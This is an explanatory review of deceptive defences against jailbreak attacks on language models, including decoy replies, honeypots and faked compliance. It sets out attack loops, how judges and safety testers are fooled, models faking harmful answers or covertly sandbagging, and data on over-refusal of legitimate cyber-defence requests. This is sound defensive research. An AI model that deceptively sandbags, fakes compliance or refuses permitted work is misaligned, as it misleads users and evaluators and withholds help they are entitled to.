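1. A language model reads the target model's reply and decides whether it is a refusal. An ordinary answer goes out unchanged. If the reply is a refusal, the language model sums up the topic of the request in at most five words.
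2. A second model writes a decoy from this summary.
3. A third model, the surrogate judge, stands in for the attacker's judge. If it finds the decoy unconvincing, it gives reasons, and the second model tries again. The loop ends when the surrogate judge calls the decoy harmful or the attempts run out, in which case ProAct sends the last version.

A typical decoy consists of an agreement to help, followed by a meaningless string of emoji or hexadecimal characters presented as coded instructions.

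The loop selects decoys that look harmful, and no later step checks that they are harmless. To keep them harmless, ProAct relies on the second model's instructions and on showing that model only a short summary of the request, which gives it less information to use if it starts to provide real help.

Soosahabi and Namsani's system, Contextual Misdirection via Progressive Engagement (CMPE), starts from the opposite event. ProAct acts when the target model refuses, although an operator can also connect it to other filters. CMPE acts when the target model complies and a guardrail catches the harmful answer. A language model then writes a reply in three parts to replace that answer:

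1. One or two sentences that sound willing to help.
2. About 200 words of text on the same subject. The program takes the words of the request, adds some connecting words, shuffles them all and has the model expand the jumble into prose. A request about picking the lock on a neighbour's door might become a paragraph about neighbours, doors and locks that explains nothing.
3. A detailed follow-up question, as if the conversation were going well.

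Shuffling the words protects the middle part because the model that expands them no longer has a clear request to fulfil. The model writes the opening and the question from the original request, so shuffling doesn't protect them, but they are too short to reveal much.

Ordinary models often refuse to handle harmful requests even to write decoys, so Soosahabi and Namsani used a version of Llama 3 from which someone had removed the tendency to refuse. They also tried instructing this model to write misleading replies, but it sometimes gave genuinely harmful answers instead. When it did follow the instruction, the judge often dismissed the result as irrelevant. An operator therefore can't safely rely on such a model alone to produce decoys.

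### How well the fake successes worked

Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct against four automated attacks. PAIR, TAP and DAGR revise a single prompt after each reply, while X-Teaming spreads a harmful request over a conversation. The tests covered six target models and four collections of harmful requests, or 24 combinations per attack. The averages below come from the published result for each combination.

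| Attack | Average ASR without ProAct | Average ASR with ProAct | Range with ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 34% | 1% | 0–4% |
| TAP | 42% | 4% | 0–21% |
| DAGR | 78% | 21% | 2–46% |
| X-Teaming | 85% | 42% | 3–80% |

The paper's headline reduction of "up to 94%" comes from a single combination, in which TAP's success rate against a small Qwen model fell from 94% to zero. On HarmBench with the same model, the success rate fell from 57% to 3% for PAIR but only from 100% to 52% for X-Teaming. ProAct did worst against X-Teaming on Llama 3 8B, where the rate fell from 79% to 69%. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the success rate with ProAct was below 5% in 48 of the 96 combinations. In 18 of those, it was already below 5% without ProAct.

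Most of the tests used 50 or 100 requests. Zhao and colleagues repeated one with all 3,817 requests in AIR-Bench. With ProAct in place, X-Teaming succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in 29.7% of cases, compared with 11% in the sample of 100. Without ProAct, it succeeded in about 89% of cases in both tests, so the decoys still helped a great deal, but less than the smaller test indicated.

X-Teaming probably does better than the other attacks because its conversations can begin innocently, and if the model never refuses, ProAct never sends a decoy. Having ProAct also send a decoy whenever an output filter flagged a response closed much of this gap. With GPT-4.1-mini as the target, X-Teaming's average success rate was 30% against ProAct alone, 15% against an output filter alone, and below 1% against the combination. The combination didn't help against DAGR, which succeeded 37% of the time,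 compared with 35% against ProAct alone.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the gains to ProAct needing fewer detections. An ordinary filter has to catch every harmful turn in a long attack, whereas ProAct may need to catch only one, because the attack stops when it receives what looks like a success. This holds only for attack programs that stop at the first apparent success, as these do.

Writing convincing decoys takes a capable model. In one comparison, using GPT-5 instead of the smallest decoy-writing model cut the attack success rate from 35% to 19%. A better surrogate judge made little difference, and a better refusal detector made none. Each ordinary request required about 377 extra tokens, nearly all for reading the conversation, while a harmful request required about 2,300.

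### Who decided that an attack had succeeded

The ASR figures for ProAct come from the attack programs' own reports. If an attack stopped because its judge accepted a decoy, Zhao and colleagues counted the run as a successful defence. They do not describe any human check of the remaining successes or of whether the decoys were harmless. By default, GPT-4.1-mini served as the attacker, the attacker's judge and the model behind all three steps of ProAct, so the surrogate judge was unusually similar to the judge it stood in for. GPT-5 rated 100 decoys at an average of 4.5 on a scale from 1 (no compliance) to 5 (full compliance), which partly addresses this concern.

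Soosahabi and Namsani ran the attacks PAIR, GPTFuzz and AutoDAN-Turbo on 50 harmful goals each against Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, and the Llama 3 version without refusals. In every run, the classifier Llama Guard 3 inspected the target's answers. When it found one harmful, the system returned either a refusal or a CMPE decoy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.5 then reviewed every claimed success that wasn't a CMPE decoy, and a person settled the two models' disagreements. The researchers also confirmed that the decoys contained nothing harmful.

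| Attack and target | Claimed successes against refusals | Confirmed | Claimed successes against decoys | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna | 8 | 5 | 43 | 0 |
| PAIR, Llama 3 | 12 | 5 | 47 | 0 |
| GPTFuzz, Vicuna | 23 | 10 | 48 | 0 |
| GPTFuzz, Llama 3 | 22 | 10 | 48 | 1 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Vicuna | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Llama 3 | 13 | 8 | 26 | 0 |

When the guardrail returned decoys instead of refusing, the confirmed attack success rate fell from 10% to zero for PAIR, from 20% to between zero and 2% for GPTFuzz, and from 6% and 16% to zero for AutoDAN-Turbo. In all, 41 of 300 runs produced harmful output when the guardrail refused, compared with one when it returned decoys.

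Even against refusals, only 41 of the 84 claimed successes were real. The attacks on ProAct used other judges, so their share of false claims may differ. If it was close to half, the attack success rates with and without ProAct both overstate how often an attacker obtained something harmful.

An attack with no successes in 50 runs could still have a true success rate of almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For AutoDAN-Turbo against Vicuna, confirmed successes fell from three with refusals to none with decoys, but this difference could be due to chance. If decoys had no effect and three of the 100 runs succeeded, all three would fall in the refusal group about one time in eight.

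The decoys also shortened the search. GPTFuzz stopped after about seven rounds on average, compared with 34 to 38 against refusals, and PAIR after 16 to 20 instead of 41 to 45. Much of the drop in confirmed ASR therefore comes from programs stopping before they had used all their tries. AutoDAN-Turbo, however, claimed only five successes against Vicuna and usually used all its tries without finding anything. Soosahabi and Namsani suggest that misleading scores had left it with fewer good strategies to build on. Vicuna's own refusals may also have contributed, since they contained nothing for Llama Guard to replace.

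The attacking and target models were old or weak. GPTFuzz used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write its prompts, AutoDAN-Turbo used the first version of Google's small Gemma model, and the targets had 13 billion and eight billion parameters. A stronger attacker might write prompts that get more harmful answers past Llama Guard.

### Misdirection over a whole conversation

ProAct and CMPE start only after a refusal or a harmful answer. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts earlier, while an attacker is still working towards the request, and becomes more deceptive as an attack looks more likely. The system is named after the honeypot, a decoy computer system that security staff set up to attract and study intruders.

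HoneyTrap divides the work among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions:

- The Threat Interceptor assesses each message. If a message looks suspicious, it waits a little and then gives a vague reply, with longer delays as the attack develops.
- The Misdirection Controller writes the decoys. They start as partial answers and become more elaborate, with technical language that suggests progress but gives the attacker nothing to act on. It keeps a record of earlier decoys so that later ones fit them.
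- The Forensic Tracker analyses the conversation and reports the attacker's methods.
- The System Harmonizer combines the other agents' output and decides how strongly to respond.

The trigger has to distinguish harmful requests from similar harmless ones. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker leads up to a request for a defamatory article claiming that an American president is a drug addict. The paper also classes a request for an article about a politician's substance abuse as a harmless question that HoneyTrap should answer normally.

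Li and colleagues wrote 100 attack conversations of three to ten turns and collected 100 harmless ones for comparison. Three language models judged the replies for harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5, on which 2 meant a misleading reply. The published rates for each type of attack work out to the following numbers of successful attacks out of 100:

| Target model | HoneyTrap | Best of four other defences |
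|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 25 |

HoneyTrap roughly halved the number of successful attacks on Llama and did better still on Gemini. On the two OpenAI models, its lead is only two or three conversations, which could be chance. All four models date from 2023 or 2024. The comparison can't show how much the deception contributed, because HoneyTrap differs from the other defenses in other ways, such as how it detects an attack. Because the conversations were written in advance, a decoy couldn't lead the attacker to ask a less effective next question.

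Li and colleagues report that HoneyTrap remained effective in a separate test against an attacker who could adapt, and that it made attacks take more time and computing. They report that their measure of the attacker's resource use was 149% higher with HoneyTrap than with the other defences.

### Models trained to fail harmlessly

A separate decoy system offers no protection against someone who has the model's weights, because they can run the model without it. Some attackers who have the weights, or an interface that lets them alter token probabilities, can also stop the model from writing a refusal. William_S proposed decoy answers for roughly this situation.

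Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Deflection*, trained models to change the subject when they can't refuse. They had GPT-4o turn each of 100 harmful instructions into a harmless question on the same topic. A question about how to steal from a museum became one about how museums protect their collections. For each instruction, they produced pairs of replies that opened with the same agreeable phrase, such as "Sure, here is a breakdown". The preferred reply went on to answer the harmless question, and the rejected one answered the harmful instruction. With 34 openings, this gave 3,400 pairs.

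The training method, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), makes the preferred reply more likely than the rejected one. The main part of the quantity it minimizes is

−log σ(β × (log P(safe) − log P(harmful))),

where P is the probability the model gives to each reply, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how much the difference counts. If both replies are equally likely, this comes to log 2, or about 0.69. It approaches zero as the safe reply becomes much more likely. A second term raises the probability of the safe reply by itself, which keeps the model's writing close to the examples.

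Rachidy and colleagues then tested their defence against an attack that suppresses refusals, using 520 harmful requests and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the answers. The defence lowered the attack success rate from 89% to 9% for Llama 3.2 3B, from 95% to 13% for Mistral 7B and from 93% to 35% for Llama 2 7B. It hardly changed the models' scores on short tests of knowledge and reasoning. An earlier defence, which trains a model to return to refusing after a harmful start, lowered the rate only to 59% on Llama 2.

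The training method mattered a great deal. Direct preference optimization, the better-known method from which CPO was derived, taught the model the preferences in the training examples but left ASR at 73% on Llama 3.2 3B. A developer who checked only how well the model had learned those preferences would have missed the high ASR.

When someone asked for something harmful without suppressing refusals, the trained models still openly refused 86% to 98% of the time, so Strategic Deflection leaves the error oracle in place for an ordinary caller. Unlike the fake successes, its replies can be accurate, as with a description of museum security. However, they answer a different question, and an attacker who reads them will notice.

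Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, also kept refusals as the first line of defence and tried to improve what the model outputs when they fail. According to their ICML slides, once an attack gets through, current models are more likely to produce the more harmful answers than the poor ones, which is the reverse of what a developer would want.

The team collected 5,000 "honeypot" replies that most automatic judges classify as harmful but that have little practical use. One explains how to send hate mail to a public figure, using invisible stamps and an envelope addressed to the wrong city. Four automatic judges classified it as harmful, but a human did not. The model is trained to avoid both honeypots and harmful replies. An extra training term slightly favours honeypots over harmful replies, so that the model is more likely to give a honeypot if the safeguard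 fails. Developers can add this term to other safety training.

The team tried the method on three models with 8 billion to 14 billion parameters. On one of them, Qwen3 8B, attacks succeeded slightly less often, and human annotators found the remaining replies less usable and often nonsensical. The human ratings matter more because an automatic attack success rate (ASR) counts a convincing honeypot as a successful attack. A developer who relied on ASR alone could conclude that the training had achieved little, even if attackers were now getting nonsense.

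### Misleading someone who copies a model

Someone can copy a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. The questions may all be harmless, so a filter for harmful requests won't refuse them. False answers can spoil the copy or leave a mark in it that the original model's owner can recognize later.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, used honeypots to catch adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a neural network misclassifies them. HoneypotNet, a 2025 system, used honeypots against model copying instead. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes it as adding a layer to the model that plants a hidden behaviour in any copy. The behaviour appears only in copies, so the original's owner can test a suspicious model for it.

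That helps the owner prove a theft after it has happened. *Let Them Steal* proposes to interfere during the copying. A copier who wants to cover everything a model knows has to decide what to ask about next, and the "knowledge honeypot" steers those choices towards decoys. A copier who follows up on earlier answers is open to this misdirection, as are the attacks that revise their prompts after each reply. Someone working through a list of questions written in advance would be much harder to mislead.

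*HoneyRoute* (2026) moves the decision to use a decoy to the gateway that distributes incoming requests among a provider's models. The gateway sends suspicious traffic to a cheap honeypot model, which keeps the conversation going but reveals little. If the gateway correctly identifies someone trying to copy a model, they train their copy on the honeypot's output instead of the target model's. The design also covers jailbreaks and attempts to steal a model's hidden instructions.

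Soosahabi and Namsani mention that attackers may also try to copy an AI agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. They cite research from 2026 in which a defence based on deception made a harness harder to reconstruct from outside while leaving the agent almost as useful. They also note that their formulas would need to be extended for such cases, because the formulas treat each attack as either a success or a failure. Copying can partly succeed, and a copier can tolerate some false answers if the copy still does most of what he needs, so a defence has to be judged by how good the copy is.

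## Whether an attacker can tell a decoy from a real answer

A decoy stops working once the attacker finds out that it is false. How soon that happens depends on its verifiability, meaning how cheaply he can find out, counted in time, money, expertise and extra queries. The cost varies enormously with what he asked for. The figures in this table are only rough:

| What the attacker asked for | How he can expose a false answer | Cost |
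|---|---|---|
| A password or access key | Try it | Seconds |
| A short program | Run it | Seconds to minutes |
| A published fact | Look it up | Minutes |
| A procedure in a specialist field | Ask an expert or carry it out | Days to months, plus materials |
| A private fact about someone | Find a person with access to the records | Possibly out of reach |

Suppose the attacker has 40 hours for checking and one apparent success in 15 is real, as in the earlier example. If each check takes all 40 hours, he can make only one and has a 7% chance of finding a real success. If a check takes four hours, he can make ten and his chance is 51%. If it takes a minute, he can make 2,400 and is practically certain to find one. When checks are that quick, decoys delay him by a quarter of an hour, which is why Soosahabi and Namsani leave such cases out of their model.

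The attacker doesn't have to test a whole answer to expose it. One false detail is enough, so a long procedure is only as hard to expose as its most easily checked claim. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, give an example in which the open model QwQ-32B answered a harmful request with a list of chemicals and instructions for making them. Two of the chemicals, "Neuroxin-9" and "Cyanide-12", do not exist. Carrying out the recipe would take a laboratory, but searching for either name takes less than a minute. (The search can't confirm that an answer is real, so he may still need the laboratory for answers that pass it.)

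Whether a decoy is detected also depends on whether a person or a program checks it. Soosahabi and Namsani designed their CMPE decoys to mislead automatic judges, not human readers. Anyone who read the paragraph about neighbours, doors and locks would see that it doesn't explain how to pick a lock. These decoys can therefore do a lot to hinder an unattended search, but much less to hinder an attacker who reads the results.

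### Models that fake a harmful answer

Some language models write more convincing decoys without a separate system to produce them. Panfilov and colleagues gave more than 80 models plainly harmful requests. In the prompt, they told each model that it could not be honest, helpful and harmless all at once, and asked it to give up one of the three by refusing, complying, or giving a deliberately flawed answer while pretending to comply. The prompt included arguments and an example for each option.

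Grok 4 and Grok 3 mini tended to fake, but Grok 3 did not. Among Google's Gemini models, newer and larger ones faked more often. GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 almost never faked. Qwen3-32B faked in 19% of cases when it reasoned before answering and in 5% when it didn't, but the three smaller Qwen3 models faked slightly more often without reasoning.

Panfilov and colleagues looked for what makes some models fake answers, but neither the type of training, the use of reasoning, nor a model's score on a test of lying under pressure predicted which models would. Because the prompt suggested faking, these results can't show how often the models would do it without that suggestion.

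In a second test, the team told the models to write fake answers, removed the replies that still refused, and gave the rest to eight automatic judges. The fakes from Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.91 and those from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.93 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The judges included StrongREJECT and HarmScore, whose developers had tried to separate accurate answers from merely compliant ones. Llama Guard was the hardest to fool, probably because it also misses many answers that really are harmful. More capable models generally wrote better fakes, but GPT-5's averaged only 0.15.

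The 2023 LessWrong post that proposed decoy answers conceded that an attacker might cope with them because evaluating an answer is easier than writing one. These results suggest the opposite for language models judging specialist text. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that current models may be better at writing harmful instructions than at finding the errors in them.

### Detecting fakes from inside the model

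Someone with access to a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, can do better than the judges. Panfilov and colleagues instructed a model to state facts honestly or dishonestly and recorded its activations as it did so. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two apart.

To test the probe, they needed answers they knew were false, so they used school maths problems reworded to sound harmful. They first found the problems that a model could solve in a harmless wording, then told it to answer the harmful-sounding versions of those problems dishonestly. If it got one wrong, they counted the answer as a fake.

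The probe's results depended heavily on the model. Its F1 score, which combines the share of fake replies it found with the share of replies it flagged that were fake, was 96% for QwQ-32B but only 8% for Qwen3-4B. On three 32-billion-parameter models, the probe flagged over 99% of the faked replies to harmful requests and under 5% of replies to ordinary ones. It failed on a model specially trained so that its written reasoning did not reflect how it reached its answers.

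An attacker with black-box access can't see the model's activations, so he can't use a probe. But when GPT-5 read the models' written reasoning and their answers, it detected the faked maths answers about as well as the probe did. A provider that shows callers the full reasoning may therefore let them detect decoys that the model itself writes.

### Safety testers who count decoys as breaches

Outside safety testers often have the same access as an attacker and use the same kinds of judges, so decoys fool them too. In the earlier example, the guardrail missed 5% of harmful answers and the judge accepted 70% of decoys. A tester who relied on that judge would record a breach in 71% of attempts, although only 5% produced anything harmful. If the same guardrail refused openly, the tester would record about 5%.

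In Soosahabi and Namsani's experiment with PAIR on Vicuna, decoys eliminated the confirmed successes, but a tester who trusted the claimed successes would have concluded that the decoys made the system five times worse.

Panfilov and colleagues cite a similar effect in real evaluations by OpenAI and Anthropic, where a model seemed to go along with a jailbreak but actually gave a safe reply. These "nuanced redirects" caused errors in the automatic scoring.

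Testers who know that a system uses decoys can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real breach as a decoy. An operator who dislikes a finding can likewise claim that it was a decoy. If a separate system produces the decoys, the operator can settle such disputes by recording every reply that it replaces and showing the record to trusted testers, or by turning the decoys off for them. If the model fakes answers by itself, there is no such record, and testers would need a probe, which for a closed model requires the provider's cooperation. Panfilov and colleagues could try their probe only on open models.

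### Judges that are harder to fool

Automatic judges disagree even without deliberate decoys. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) ran an attack called I-GCG with three language models as the judge. The reported attack success rate (ASR) was 6% with one judge and 88% with another, although both had the same instructions. They ran the attack separately for each judge, so part of the difference may come from variation between runs.

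Davis and colleagues propose a method they call the semantic reconstruction game. The judge no longer has to decide in one step whether a response answers a request:

1. A language model sees only the response and writes down the request that it would answer. It leaves out anything that the response merely repeats or declines to provide. If nothing remains, the attack has failed.
2. A language model writes five other requests that resemble the original but ask for something different.
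3. In five separate comparisons, a language model sees the original request, the reconstructed one and one of the five alternatives. It picks the one that asks for the same thing as the original, or neither.
4. The attack counts as successful if the reconstructed request wins at least three of the five comparisons.

With this method, the reported ASR for I-GCG was between 36% and 48%, depending on the judge model. Davis and colleagues also tested the method on responses that people had labelled. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was at most 0.012 for each of three kinds of refusal. For substantive answers that fulfilled the request, its error was 0.43, so it misses many real successes. An ordinary judge's error on those answers was 0.62. All the judge models had only 8 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

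None of the main experiments used deliberate decoys, but the method should reject some of them. Given a CMPE paragraph, it would probably reconstruct a request for general remarks about doors and locks. Given a description of how museums protect their collections, it would not reconstruct a question about stealing from one. But a recipe with invented chemicals could easily pass, because it reads like an answer to the original request, and the game checks whether a response matches the request but not whether it is correct.

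An attacker can also make his existing judges stricter, but they then reject more real successes as well as more decoys, as the test with six combined judges showed. Soosahabi and Namsani tried warning PAIR's judge about decoys. Their new instructions said that the target might return a reply that looked cooperative but was useless, and that only concrete information that would help with the task should get a high score. Whenever the judge scored a reply as a success, the program sent the same prompt three times and counted the success only if at least two of the replies passed.

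Even so, 35 of the 37 claimed successes were decoys, so the warning alone did not make this judge reliable. The other two were real, compared with none for the unwarned judge, but a difference of two successes in 50 goals could easily be chance. The average search took 26 rounds, compared with 20 for the unwarned judge.

### Comparing the answers to a repeated question

Sending the prompt three times may have helped so little because the judge scored each reply separately. Comparing the replies could reveal more, because real answers to the same question should agree on the main points, while CMPE reshuffles the words for every decoy and produces a different paragraph each time.

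Suppose an answer depends on one number, and the guardrail treats a repeated prompt the same way each time. Decoys give a random one of ten plausible values in each reply, while real answers give the same value 90% of the time. At first, an apparent success has a 6.9% chance of being real. If a second reply gives the same number, the chance rises to 40%, and if a third does too, it rises to 86%. An attacker who kept only answers with the same number in all three replies would lose about a fifth of the real ones, but only one decoy in a hundred would get through. Two extra queries could therefore save the attacker many expensive checks.

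An operator can keep decoys consistent by storing each one and returning it whenever the same prompt comes back, but reworded questions are harder to match to a stored decoy. HoneyTrap's record of earlier decoys could help within a conversation, but not if the attacker repeats the question from another account that the operator hasn't linked to the first.

Consistency is only a clue, however. A model that has learned something false may repeat it every time, and a real answer may vary because models generate text partly at random.

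### When the attacker knows about the decoys

An operator can't expect to keep the use of decoys secret for long. Unlike ML-KEM's fallback key, a text decoy may fail against an attacker who knows the system uses decoys, so its usefulness depends on how well it still works on attackers who have been warned.

The best evidence comes from decoys planted in software. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, studied AI agents that search source code for vulnerabilities. In 300 recorded runs, the agents spent 74% of their time checking possible vulnerabilities, and checking one took about 11 times as long as thinking of it. They abandoned 63% of the checks they started. To make agents waste time on such checks, the team built RedHerring, a system that adds code resembling a published vulnerability but puts the dangerous part behind a condition that no input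 can satisfy.

One such condition requires a number whose square leaves a particular remainder. Suppose the square has to leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 21. No whole number has such a square, and anyone who knows that 21 is 3 × 7 can prove it quickly. A number that leaves 5 when divided by 21 leaves 2 when divided by 3, but squares only ever leave 0 or 1. In RedHerring, the divisor has over 600 digits and only the defender knows its two prime factors. The defender can use them to prove that the code is safe. Cryptographers believe that it is infeasible for anyone else to decide whether a suitable number exists.

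Zhang and colleagues planted five decoys in each of 70 code samples from 33 open-source projects, and had agents based on five models search them for up to three hours each. A vulnerability counted only if the agent found an input that triggered it when the program ran, so no judge could mistake a decoy for a success. The agents confirmed 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real vulnerabilities in the code with decoys than in the original code.

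The team then warned one of the models, Qwen3.8-Flash, that the code might contain decoys that no input could trigger. The decoys still reduced the number of confirmed vulnerabilities it found by 37.2%, compared with a warned agent searching the original code. Without the warning, the reduction was 60.4%. The warned agent still devoted about 30% of its output to the decoys.

Suspecting a decoy doesn't necessarily save the agent much work. In an example from the XML library libxml2, the agent suspected a decoy but kept returning to the code and submitted five inputs, none of which worked.

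The agent also found fewer vulnerabilities in code without decoys when it was warned. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agent treating real vulnerabilities with suspicion. Announcing decoys may therefore discourage attackers a little by itself. Soosahabi and Namsani cite earlier research in which believing that a system used deception deterred people.

This is a single experiment with one warned model, and the team ran each configuration only once because of the cost. They left out Claude and GPT models because these refused the task. The warning described the decoys only in general terms, as inserted code that looks vulnerable but that no input can trigger. An attacker who had studied how RedHerring builds them would know more than this agent did.

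Decoys in a model's answers should pose the same basic problem for the attacker. Knowing that some answers are false doesn't tell him which ones, so he has to check them or risk discarding real ones. PAIR's judge also accepted many decoys after a warning. But the 37.2% figure is weak evidence of how well text decoys would do, because RedHerring's decoys are unusually hard to expose. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the difficult condition with one that an agent could see was impossible by reading it, the decoys were less effective even against an unwarned agent. Many text decoys have a similar weakness, such as naming a chemical that doesn't exist.

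The two attackers also learn different things from a failed test. An agent that tries one input without success hasn't shown that the code is safe, because another input might work. Someone who asked a model for a complete program and finds that it doesn't run has learned that this answer is useless. Laboratory procedures are closer to RedHerring, since an attacker whose experiment fails may suspect his own technique or materials before he suspects the instructions. A decoy procedure could waste his time even if he knew that the operator used decoys, as long as it contained nothing he could disprove by looking it up.

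## What decoys cost honest users, and whether deceiving them is acceptable

An honest user who sets off the guardrail by mistake can also receive a decoy, and unlike a warned attacker, she may not know that decoys exist. Because honest users far outnumber attackers, even a fairly accurate detector sends most of its decoys to honest users.

### Who receives the decoys

Suppose a service gets one request from each of a million users, and 100 of the requests are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones. The service then sends decoys to 95 attackers and about 5,000 honest users, so fewer than 2% of the decoys reach an attacker. Catching all 100 attackers would barely change that share, but halving the rate of wrong flags would nearly double it to 3.7%.

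The operator could refuse openly at first and send a decoy only after flagging the same user several times. If the detector's mistakes were independent, only 25 of the 5,000 honest users would have a second request flagged. But someone who has just received a refusal usually asks for the same thing in other words, and the detector may well repeat its mistake. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied legitimate requests that language models had refused. On average, the models had also refused 32.7% of the ten requests most similar to each of these. The last two columns of this table use that figure as a rough estimate of the chance of another wrong flag:

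| Flags before a decoy | Attackers deceived | Honest users deceived, independent mistakes | Attackers' share | Honest users deceived, repeated mistakes | Attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 5,000 | 2% | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2 | 90 | 25 | 78% | 1,635 | 5% |
| 3 | 86 | fewer than 1 | over 99% | 535 | 14% |

The table assumes that everybody tries again. Honest users probably give up sooner than attack programs do, which would improve the shares.

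Waiting lets attackers recover some of the feedback that decoys are supposed to deny them. In a sample of successful PAIR attacks on an input filter, Zhao and colleagues found that 12% got through at the first step, 26% within two steps, 36% within three and 80% within four. If a decoy always ends the attack, sending one at the first flag would have stopped 88% of these attacks, compared with 64% at the third flag and only 20% at the fourth. By these figures, an operator who waited for the third flag would lose about a quarter of the protection and spare almost nine in ten of the honest users. An attacker could avoid the decoys by opening a new account after every refusal or two, unless the operator can link the accounts.

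### Defenders who sound like attackers

Some users can face a much higher rate than the 0.5% average. Campbell and colleagues collected 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet the models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The count includes vague advice and suggestions to consult a professional, so outright refusals were less common. All three models date from 2024, and current ones may do better or worse.

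The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weaknesses in a machine) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others.

The models refused 21.8% of requests from students who mentioned that they were authorized and 11.6% of requests from those who didn't. When the researchers reworded the first group's requests to remove the mention of authorization, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to distrust such statements because attackers often make them falsely. An honest user who responds to a refusal by explaining who she is may therefore trigger the second flag.

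If 1% of the million requests in the example came from defenders like these, and the detector wrongly flagged 12.2% of those requests, the defenders would receive 1,220 decoys, about a quarter of the total.

A student who gets an open refusal can reword the question, ask a teammate or look in the manual. If she gets a decoy, she may apply settings that do nothing and move on to the next machine. Campbell and colleagues worry that an AI agent doing the same work could get no help, leave a system exposed and still report the task as complete. A developer can program an agent to raise the alarm when it gets a refusal, but the agent would miss a decoy because it looks like a normal answer.

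It's unclear how much harm decoys would do in practice. Soosahabi and Namsani did not study their effects on honest users. They point out that the same detection decisions trigger both refusals and decoys, so replacing refusals with decoys doesn't affect any additional people. However, the people already affected would receive a decoy instead of a refusal.

Zhao and colleagues claim that ProAct has no effect on a model's usefulness. Their evidence is IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit or a required format. Two models each scored exactly the same with and without ProAct. But ProAct acts only on refusals, and a model has little reason to refuse a request for a text of a certain length. The result shows that ProAct doesn't change ordinary answers, but Zhao and colleagues did not test its effect on harmless requests that sound harmful, like those from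 the competition.

ProAct's coded decoys could waste a lot of an honest user's time. The example in its instructions includes a meaningless string and an address for decoding it.

### Whether the benefit justifies the deception

One argument for decoys is that they deny an automated search the help it gets from refusals and, if they work as intended, contain nothing harmful. Another is that someone who asks for help with a crime has no right to a truthful reply. I think most people would accept this for the 95 attackers in the example, but the 5,000 honest users did nothing to lose that right.

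The case for deceiving honest users has to be that their loss is small compared with the harm prevented. Decoys deceive about 53 honest users for each attacker, and they prevent harm only if the attacker would otherwise have succeeded. In Soosahabi and Namsani's experiments, 41 of 300 attacks succeeded against refusals and one against decoys, so decoys changed the outcome about 13% of the time. On these figures, one successful attack would have to do about 400 times as much harm as giving one honest user a decoy instead of a refusal. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous could easily meet that condition, while advice on picking a lock probably wouldn't. The calculation is very rough because the attacks used weak models, but it suggests that operators should limit decoys to the gravest subjects, if they use them at all.

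The calculation also leaves out users who never receive a decoy. Once people know that a service sometimes gives deliberately useless answers, they have some reason to doubt all its answers. A defender in the position of the competition's students would have to treat about one answer in eight as possibly false.

The more convincing a decoy is, the more it can harm an honest user. An honest user who reads a CMPE paragraph will see that it is useless, so she loses little more than she would with a refusal. Fooling a human attacker requires decoys that hold up under closer inspection, and honest users are more likely to rely on those. Accurate replies to a different question, as in Strategic Deflection, would harm them less. In database theory, censors that lie to protect secrets also mislead mainly the people who trust them.

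Decoys also make appeals much harder. A user who doesn't know she was blocked can't report the mistake, so the operator loses that feedback. The operator could have staff review a sample of the decoys instead, but they would often have to guess from the request alone whether the user was honest, which is what the detector got wrong.

### What developers have promised

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, contains rules that bear on decoys. According to a passage quoted in the commentary *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Sandbagging here means deliberately giving a poorer answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do. Claude doesn't have to give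 its reasons, but it should be a "transparent conscientious objector" and make clear that it isn't helping.

A Claude model that wrote decoys for its own users would break this rule. Whether the rule covers a separate decoy system is less clear. In the preface to *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic limits the document to its "mainline, general-access Claude models" and says that some specialized models don't fully fit it. A model that only writes decoys could be one of those. But users would still take its output for Claude's, so exempting it would defeat much of the rule's purpose.

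Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a similar kind of covert limit on June 9, 2026, less than five months after publishing the constitution. Goldman (2026) reported the case for *Fortune* in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. One paragraph of the 319-page system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, disclosed that the model would give weakened help with some work on developing advanced language models, and that this would be "not visible to the user". Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that the limit would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to violate its terms.

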